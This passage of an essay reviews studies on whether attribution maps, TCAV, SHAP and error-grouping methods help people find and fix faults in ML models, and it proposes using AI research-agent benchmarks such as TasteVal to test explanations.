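The maps clearly exposed only one fault, a shortcut based on the background. The researchers had pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of only sky or bamboo with 97% accuracy. Thirteen of the fifteen methods produced maps whose similarity to an ideal map, which highlights only the background, was between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two scored below 0.08.

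For the second fault, they gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. The maps for these images looked much like those from a network trained with the correct labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Influence functions seemed more promising in a small test on 50 mislabelled images, where a developer would have had to check an average of 11% of the training set.

The third fault was a network that had lost part of its training. When the researchers reset its weights to random values from the top layer down, several methods kept producing nearly the same maps. One was the deconvolutional network that Zeiler and Fergus used on AlexNet. This doesn't undermine their redesign, because they were studying the first two layers. But such pictures would be a poor guide to a fault in a higher layer.

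The fourth was an unfamiliar input, such as a picture of clothing given to a network trained on handwritten digits. The maps again often looked like those from a network trained on clothing, although most methods ranked the individual pixels quite differently for the two networks.

The researchers then asked 54 people, most of them with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated their willingness to recommend each model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the average ratings:

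| Map shown | Normal model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad: gradients averaged over noisy copies | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two methods, participants clearly preferred the normal model. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty one slightly higher.

Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could see without a map. The model that relied on backgrounds probably got most predictions right, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs. A majority of participants said that its map did not highlight what they had expected, so the maps probably helped. However, every participant saw maps, so the study cannot show how people would have done without them. Some may have noticed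 the shortcut from the photographs alone, since every beagle was standing in a canyon.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a control group and tested whether it matters if people know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For each faulty network, the training images of one class contained a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background that the network could use as a shortcut.

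To check whether a network relied on the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did. A developer who already suspects the hospital tag can run this check without an explanation method, so explanations would be most valuable when nobody suspects a problem.

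The attribution maps highlighted the tag in faulty networks, but they also did so in networks that ignored it. The table gives the similarity between each method's map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
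| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps were almost useless for telling the two kinds of network apart. A developer who trusted them might collect new photographs to fix a shortcut the network had never learned. The maps also largely missed the blurred background, with similarities of at most 0.35.

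TCAV, a method based on concept activation vectors, gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but only when someone tested for them, and it did not detect the blur. Its scores for the parts of the hand that radiologists inspect did not show that a network was using the tag.

The researchers compared maps from faulty and normal networks on ordinary images to imitate a developer who has never seen the shortcut. They conclude that the maps would not alert the developer to it. Their results are less clear, because the maps did differ in the tag experiments, where their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But a developer usually has no normal network for comparison, and maps from two normal networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods on this task, and is more optimistic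 that some can reveal unknown shortcuts.

In the accompanying user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: normal model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
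| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for unwarned people. That is a little harsh, because unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated both at 4. A rating of 3 might prompt a closer look, but nobody could tell from it which images to collect.

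### Data scientists who trust their tools too much

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so that people can plot each feature's effect. The researchers had planted problems that other data scientists had described as common in their work:

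| Planted problem | Participants who found it, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Ages of 10% of high earners replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Data from 1994 too old for current use | 10 |

These results are worse than they look, because the researchers asked directly about the affected features. Simple checks would have revealed some of the problems without any model. Counting the people at each age would show a spike at 38, and listing the job categories would show the three names for federal employees. Every participant had one of the two tools, so the study cannot show whether the tools made people more or less likely to run such checks.

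One task came closer to choosing a fix, because participants had to suggest ways to improve the model using explanations for 20 people it had misclassified. Eight of the 11 recognised that 20 cases were too few to go on, which was the difficulty the researchers had in mind.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious, and even when the researchers had altered the explanations to make no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less. A study of whether explanations improve decisions therefore needs a group that receives meaningless explanations as well as a group that receives none.

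### Describing a group of errors

A developer who wants to collect images for a failing group first has to describe the group correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether automatic grouping helps people do this. They used Domino and a similar method called PlaneSpot on a network that detects everyday objects in photographs. For comparison, they also made groups by picking the network's errors at random, much as a developer without these tools might.

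Fifteen participants looked at groups of 20 images and wrote down where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then searched for up to 40 images matching each of the 180 descriptions, and calculated

$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy on the whole class}-\text{accuracy on the described images}$$

A description counted as correct if the gap exceeded a chosen threshold, such as 20 percentage points.

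Participants were more likely to write correct descriptions for groups from Domino and PlaneSpot than for random errors. This is good evidence that the methods help, because the researchers checked the descriptions against the network's behaviour instead of asking people whether the groups made sense. But the methods did not help reliably, and different people often wrote different descriptions of the same group.

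Participants also could not judge a description by how well it fitted the group, because the number of images that matched it had no significant association with whether it was correct. Suppose that 16 of 20 missed stop signs are in snow. If the dataset contains 1,000 snowy stop signs and the network missed only those 16, its accuracy in snow is 98.4%. The group contains only the failures, so the developer also has to look at the successes to tell whether snow is the problem.

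Johnson and colleagues point out that a company acting on a wrong description could waste a trip to photograph snowy roads or make the network worse elsewhere. They did not collect new data or retrain the network, so their study cannot show how often a correct description leads to a successful repair.

### Missing weather data

In *Use interpretability to improve and debug your ML model*, Christoph Molnar, who writes the newsletter Mindful Modeler, describes a case in which an explanation did lead to a repair. He was competing to predict how much water would flow past 26 sites in the western United States between April and July. The model had to predict this on several dates from January to July, and its later predictions should have been more accurate because more information was available by then.

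After he added new weather features, overall performance fell slightly, which did not worry him. When he broke the loss down by date, he found that it had risen sharply on the last date. To find out why, he used permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become. He shuffled values only among the predictions for the last date and found that every weather feature had an importance of zero.

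He had accidentally left out the weather values for that date. The software accepts missing values, so training produced no error message. A zero for every weather feature on a single date strongly suggested a problem with the data rather than with the model's size or training time.

Molnar says he could have found the mistake without interpretability, but calls this hindsight, because he would have had to check for missing values separately by date. That seems fair. Counting missing values is simpler than computing permutation importance, but someone has to think of doing it. The loss on each date, a behavioural signal, showed that something was wrong, and the explanation narrowed the search. He gives no figures for the repaired model.

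### Scoring the remedy

Orgad and colleagues call for more tests with human participants, citing a 2025 study by Spillner and colleagues as evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models, because the usefulness of explanations for debugging is still hard to measure.

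*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes judging explanations by whether experts catch errors and whether the resulting corrections work. In one example, a doctor learns that a diagnostic model has linked a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, and objects that the usual assumption does not hold for this patient. An AI agent then finds the part of the model responsible, compares several ways of editing it and applies the one with the fewest side effects. The paper is a research plan without results. In its example, the doctor identifies the error and the agent chooses the fix.

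A simpler study could use planted faults like those in the two studies by Adebayo and colleagues. Researchers would first train each faulty network with every remedy on a short list, such as more width, more data or balanced groups, and record the results. Participants would then choose one remedy, with or without seeing an explanation, and be scored on the accuracy it gained. Adding participants would require no more training. The limit of one choice matters because an explanation is much less useful to someone who can try every remedy.

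### AI agents as readers

AI agents now choose experiments too, and researchers can run the same agent many times under controlled conditions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments but cannot run them. A second model writes the code, runs it on a single H100 processor and reports back. The second model is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming ability don't affect the comparison.

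The benchmark has eight tasks, which include choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Each run allows 40 hours of processor time. The main score is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{multiplier}=\frac{\text{processor time the expert needs to reach a given score}}{\text{processor time the model needs to reach it}}$$

Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same limits, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best agents therefore choose experiments well enough to be serious test subjects.

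Jaffe and Sherburn did not compare choices made with and without feature-level explanations, but their design could be used to do so because they can change what the Researcher sees and hold everything else fixed. On four tasks, they withheld the validation data and the scoring rule, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. To test explanations, they could give one group of runs the ordinary reports and another group the same reports plus, for example, a list of the features associated with the model's errors. A third group would receive a similar list from an unrelated network, to check that any benefit comes from the content. Extra text may also help by making an agent think for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its multiplier was 1.38 times as high, although the difference could be due to chance.

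In an example task that they published but did not use, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool in nine languages, which contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. An SAE could show which features are active on the validation text but rarely on the chosen documents. But the Researcher already sees the loss for each language, so it would not need an SAE to notice that the model is bad at Zulu. To help, the SAE would have to identify a more specific gap, such as a missing kind of document.

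The time needed to compute explanations should also count. Suppose an agent reaches a target score in 20 hours without explanations and in 16 hours with them. The multiplier for explanations is $20/16=1.25$. If producing them takes another 6 hours, the multiplier falls to $20/22\approx0.91$, and the agent would have reached the target sooner without them.

A benefit of 25% would be hard to detect with eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn compared their two-agent arrangement with a single agent that did everything, using six runs per task, and found a ratio of 1.05 with a confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.67. If a test of explanations were equally noisy, it would need roughly four times as many tasks to distinguish a ratio of 1.25 from chance.

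The choice of baseline matters for agents as well. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents each proposed five inexpensive experiments and ranked them. The experiment an agent ranked highest was also the favorite of a panel of language models more often than a random pick would be, but there was no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. A study of explanations should therefore check whether they lead an agent to a better choice than its first idea.

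Testing whether explanations improve predictions of experimental results would take much less computation. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict each validation score. They divided each error by the typical change between scores in that run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and chance variation in training and scoring made an error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. If the researchers had saved the networks from those runs, they could add explanations of the networks to the prompts and see whether the predictions improved, without running any of the experiments again.
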